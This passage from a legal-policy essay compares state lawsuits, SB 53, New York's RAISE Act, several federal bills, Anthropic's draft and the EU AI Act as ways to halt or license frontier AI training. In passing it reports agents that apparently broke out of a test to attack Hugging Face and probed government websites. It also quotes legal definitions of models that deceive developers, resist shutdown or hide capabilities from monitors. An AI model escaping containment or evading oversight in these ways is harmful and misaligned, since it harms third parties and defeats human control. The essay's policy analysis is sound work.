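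A judge could also refuse the injunction, as California courts sometimes do under this law when granting one would make the judge do a regulator's job. Here the judge would have to decide whether a new model is more capable than last November's and supervise five companies to make sure they do not build one. This objection applies less to the attorney general's narrower case, though a judge who ordered continuous monitoring might still need an expert to supervise it.

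Federal law would also impose limits. OpenAI could raise the free-speech arguments that apply to any limit on training, but a rule about containing agents restricts conduct and has an obvious safety purpose. The major questions doctrine should not constrain California, because it concerns what Congress has delegated to federal agencies, and state courts do not have to apply it to state laws.

In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida's attorney general had already sued in June under the state's deceptive-practices law. Florida's case, like those of at least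 eight states that Boone mentions, is about harm to people who used ChatGPT, so it concerns a released product.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California also has a law written for frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, including summaries of their risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

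SB 53 covers internal use more directly than any federal statute. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face appears to have injured nobody. The attack might still qualify, though not clearly, under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

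The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the allegation that OpenAI neglected the monitoring it promised might also support such a claim. But the law gives no official the power to approve or stop a training run or release, and a developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it would be complying.

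New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will collect information and publish annual reports, but it will not issue licences or halt orders.

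Even the prohibition that Hochul removed would have let the developer judge the risk for itself and release the model unless the state sued. It also applied only to release.

### The federal attempt to displace state law

While states were claiming a role, the White House tried to limit that role. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also enlisted two agencies whose statutes long predate AI and do not mention it.

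The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on how section 5 applies to AI models. The statement was to explain when a state law that requires developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The theory is that a state requiring a model to give a less accurate answer, perhaps to avoid a discriminatory result, is requiring the developer to deceive consumers, and that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

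After the Commerce Department had identified state laws it judged too burdensome, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard would directly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both are mainly about reporting and disclosure.

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and both would have trouble doing so. An FTC policy statement is guidance, so it cannot cancel a state statute by itself. A judge would decide whether the state statute conflicts with federal law, without deferring to the agency's view. States have also enforced their own bans on unfair and deceptive practices alongside the FTC for decades. Most importantly, the theory about truthful outputs does not fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because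 neither requires a developer's model to give particular answers. The theory does not fit California's suit against OpenAI either.

The FCC has an even weaker claim, because it regulates communications by wire and radio, and a company that trains a model is not providing a communications service merely because customers reach the model over the internet. The Supreme Court warned in 1986 that an agency may not confer power upon itself, in a case where the FCC had tried to override state regulators. The D.C. Circuit applied a similar principle to broadband in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), holding that the FCC could not stop states from regulating internet providers after it had given up most of its own authority to regulate them.

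The administration's best argument is that frontier models are trained and sold nationally, and a developer that had to satisfy 50 different disclosure laws would spend a lot of effort on paperwork that did nothing for safety. That is a reason for Congress to set one standard, as some pending bills would do, but it does not give the FCC statutory authority. State officials also object to losing their powers before a federal replacement exists. In a letter opposing an earlier proposal in Congress, 36 attorneys general argued that states must be free to apply existing laws to AI and develop new ones (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

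### Who decides first

In practice, these laws bore little resemblance to licensing in the months after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training over the summer and moved resources to safety. On 25 September, after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, the company again paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

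The second pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire, one day after Bonta served a subpoena and more than six weeks before he sued. OpenAI decided when to stop, which safeguards were sufficient and when to resume, and Bonta is now trying to find out what happened. If California had required a licence, the company would have had to satisfy an official before resuming.

Unlike licensing, consumer-protection and nuisance law also put the burden of proof on the state, even though the developer has most of the evidence. Bonta complains that he still doesn't know about all the incidents. The burden matters most when a danger has not yet caused visible harm, because although these laws let officials act before an injury, the persuasive evidence usually comes from an injury that has already happened.

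These laws do affect developers before a case reaches court. A developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to build a better sandbox, and Anthropic's warning about the FTC shows that companies take the possibility seriously. General laws also cover dangers that a licensing scheme might omit because nobody foresaw them. But a penalty deters poorly if the harm could exceed what the company can pay.

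Officials would have almost no legal basis for stopping the Texas company's planned run. The company has no customers to deceive, and until something goes wrong it has injured nobody. California's unfair competition law does not normally cover conduct that takes place wholly in another state. Texas's own AI law, in force since January 2026, mostly covers systems built with the intention of causing particular harms, such as encouraging suicide. If the model's agents escaped during training and attacked a computer in San Francisco, the FTC and both states would have a case, and at least one of them could ask a judge for an emergency order. But the run would last only 29 days, and it might well be over before they had identified where the attack came from.

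## What an explicit power to halt or license looks like

A statute written for frontier AI could let officials act before anyone is harmed, without having to argue that an older law covers the technology. Four proposals would give federal officials a more explicit role. None would require a licence for training, but one would let the Commerce secretary halt it.

The most detailed of the four proposals is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which would require large developers to publish safety plans, put outside evaluators into the largest companies and create an emergency power to stop a model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On the day it was introduced in July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In the Senate,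 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938. The fourth proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, and the Senate sent Hawley's bill to one in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

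Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also working on a draft, which Semafor described in September as the only one with a chance before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report. The dispute was over whether developers should only have to disclose risks, or whether the Commerce Department should also have a continuing power to seek injunctions.

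### Who decides, and on what grounds

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

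The word "imminent" may limit officials less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so officials could argue that a risk qualifies if it exists now, even if the disaster might be a year away. A judge might object that this reading makes the word nearly useless. The reading matters for training because an unfinished model is rarely about to cause harm.

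The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary act only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system resisting shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but not on a prediction alone. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) described a broader power than the bill's text grants, covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

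The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government would have answered that the test legally ended when the agents broke into another company's computers. The government's reading seems better, but officials would not want to have to settle the question during an attack.

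Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would forbid a developer to release an advanced system unless it took part in the Energy Department's testing programme and handed over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called this a "de facto regulatory scheme", and the demands for information would be burdensome. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

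Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a federal court. The Commerce Department would have to show that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, using nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would rule "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

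The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm of not blocking it. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since the department's whole case would be about it, but a statute that lists only the harms of blocking a model would favour the developer in a close case.

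The draft was a retreat from Anthropic's June request that Congress let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted its ideas in legislative form and that the draft omitted some of those ideas (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Dario Amodei later said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

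### Who checks the developer

An emergency power is of little use if officials don't hear about the emergency. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators called "independent verification organizations", and would require the evaluators, rather than the models, to have a licence from the Commerce Department.

A developer would have to hire an evaluator if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The evaluator would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for internal use. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The evaluator could recommend changes but not order them, although Commerce Department rules could require some corrections.

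Smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety plan. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that this auditor would not need a licence.

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that they would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would require the department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill also makes evaluators immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent against lax audits.

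### Training, internal use and release

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that clearly covers every stage. An emergency order under the Act could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", in whole or in part, and would normally extend to modified versions of that model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

A developer could still dispute whether the order covers a partly trained model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. The Texas company's model would not pass 10^26 until about the 29th day, and nobody would have used it before then. A judge would probably reject this argument, because a power to suspend development would mean little if it began only when development ended. The sponsors could remove the doubt by covering any run that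 a developer expects to pass the threshold.

The bill would also require something like a licence. A large developer (one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement mostly covers who owns the company and whom to contact, and the department could not reject it on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, so a company that ignored the requirement for the whole Texas run would owe about $290,000.

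The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that sell access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so the Texas company would be exempt. For a covered company, officials could order any "proportionate" action. The bill's examples involve stopping a running system and cutting off its users, so it is doubtful that officials could order a company to stop training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts companies that start a training run as developers and could require information from them, but its prohibition applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model's release or use.

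### How long an order lasts, and what a court may review

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would begin with a provisional order:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary has to rule within 30 days of the request.
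3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if new findings support it.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A federal trial court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. An official could therefore stop the Texas run for 45 days, longer than the run would take, before the company could argue in court that the statute did not allow the order. This power is severe, but the bill at least sets a deadline and requires the secretary to state what would end the order.

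The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the department did not respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. S. 2938 has no section on judicial review, so the Administrative Procedure Act's usual rules would apply. Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

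Anthropic's draft would require the department to get a court order first. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but the department would have to persuade a judge with whatever evidence it had at the time, most of which would come from the developer. The advantage is that no official could repeat the June order without a judge's approval.

### Other federal powers and state law

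The FRONTIER Act would also take power away from federal officials. Its emergency section would be the only way for any of them, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export law for that purpose again, the developer could sue. This protection would cover only models above the threshold, so officials could still use older laws against smaller models, even though the new statute would give them no power over those models.

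States could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the targets. Laws that apply to everyone would remain in force, so California could continue to sue OpenAI for unfair competition and nuisance.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would override the same state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. That seems right based on the leaked wording, because state lawsuits are among the few existing ways to get a court order over how a company develops its models. In June, Anthropic had called for "surgical" limits on state law (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments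 to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Cimino conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor S. 2938 would generally override state AI laws.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has a law of this kind. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

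The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the duty can arise during training or before it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission told developers to estimate the total before starting a large pretraining run. The Texas chips would pass 10^25 operations on the third day. But the developer does not have to ask for permission or wait for an answer.

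The AI Office can demand documents and test the model. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission only has to find that the measure is "necessary and appropriate", even if no disaster is imminent. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

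These powers apply to models on the European market. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service, and mostly excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. If the Texas company never offered its model in Europe, the Commission could do nothing about the training run. A developer that did plan to sell there would have to assess and reduce risks from an early stage, but the Commission still could not order it to stop training.

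CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills and foreign rules were converging on four measures (a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk reduction), none of which is a power to stop training.

| Text | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
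| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department runs the tests | The developer did not take part | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No | Mostly not | Yes |

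### What a threshold of 10^26 operations misses

Both the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators like using a compute threshold because a developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The threshold also exempts small companies and most university researchers.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below this line, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could not have suspended them, however dangerous they were. Anthropic might still have counted as a frontier developer because of some larger model, but its safety plan and transparency reports would not have had to cover the smaller ones.

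The gap would grow as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. By then, the Texas company's chips could train it in less than ten days, and neither bill would apply.

LawAI gave two other reasons why a model below a computing threshold might deserve attention. The first is distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's answers. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for a model's own training and later fine-tuning, but does not mention the computing that produced those answers. The second is inference scaling, which means getting better results by letting a finished model work for longer. Thousands of copies of a modest model might do more damage together than one copy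 of a better model.

A threshold can also cover too much. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies may use more than 10^26 operations to train models that pose no unusual danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials reviewing the threshold can raise it but not lower it, even though they must consider improvements in efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower it. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary can propose a broader or narrower definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

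The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead, covering systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If renting a chip like those in Texas costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the threshold is roughly 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rental price halved, the threshold would rise to about 1.4 × 10^26, and the bill would cover fewer models just as they became easier to build. The Homeland Security secretary would have to update the definition every year, which could correct this.

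Lowering the computing threshold would help for a while. Anthropic's June proposal used 10^25 operations, combined with a test of the company's AI revenue or research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The EU has a more lasting solution, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. Congress could also cover every general-purpose model made by a company that spends enough on AI. That would include efficient models from the leading developers but miss a small company that copied their methods.

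### A licence or an emergency halt

Officials can halt a run only if they know something is wrong. OpenAI itself learned of the Hugging Face attack days late, and an official with an emergency power would probably have learned even later. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers report on the risks of internal use about every three months, but the Texas run could start and finish between two reports. A licence requirement would make the company apply to officials before the run began.

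An emergency power is also hardest to use when a model is popular. Switching it off can disrupt hospitals, banks and millions of other customers, so officials will be tempted to wait for better evidence. Refusing a licence or attaching conditions to it before a model is trained is much less disruptive, because nobody depends on the model yet.

Opponents of licensing point out that there is nothing to test before training. An official predicting a model's abilities would mostly be guessing, and might refuse a licence out of caution, since the public blames regulators more for disasters than for missed inventions. This is a serious objection to licences based on a model's predicted abilities, but a weaker one to licences based on how the company will isolate the model, protect the weights and monitor the run, all of which an inspector can check beforehand. Such a licence would not show that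 the finished model was safe, so someone would have to decide again before the company used or released it.

Licensing could also cause delays. A 30-day review could double the time needed for a 29-day training run, but a company orders 100,000 chips many months ahead and could apply while it waited for them. If a run could go ahead once a deadline passed, as drug trials can under FDA rules, the regulator couldn't block it by doing nothing. However, an overworked office might then approve dangerous runs by missing its deadline. Foreign developers would not need an American licence. A halt order would not bind them either, but it would slow down only the American company whose model caused alarm.

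People who dislike regulation disagree about which power is worse. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, like Londoño, treated unexplained intervention as worse than FDA-style approval. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned that more such orders would make companies "slow-walk new models" (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*).

Their complaint is mainly about arbitrary power. A halt order under the FRONTIER Act would need a stated basis and would expire, so the June order is weak evidence against emergency powers in general. Licensing could also be abused, because every developer would repeatedly need the same office's approval, and officials could punish a company just by asking more questions.

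The choice between a power to halt and a licensing requirement depends largely on how much warning a dangerous model gives. If tests reliably reveal a dangerous ability before it does any harm, an emergency power to halt work, combined with good reporting, should be enough, and it would interfere with far fewer projects than licensing. If a model could escape during training or hide its abilities from evaluators, license conditions imposed before training would be much more valuable.

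The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for both views. If California's allegations are right, there was a warning, but no outsider could act on it. That supports both an emergency power and a compulsory check of a company's containment before it trains models that can act on their own. The FRONTIER Act already forbids large developers from training without filing a form. If Congress let officials reject the form over an inadequate containment plan, registration would become a limited licence.
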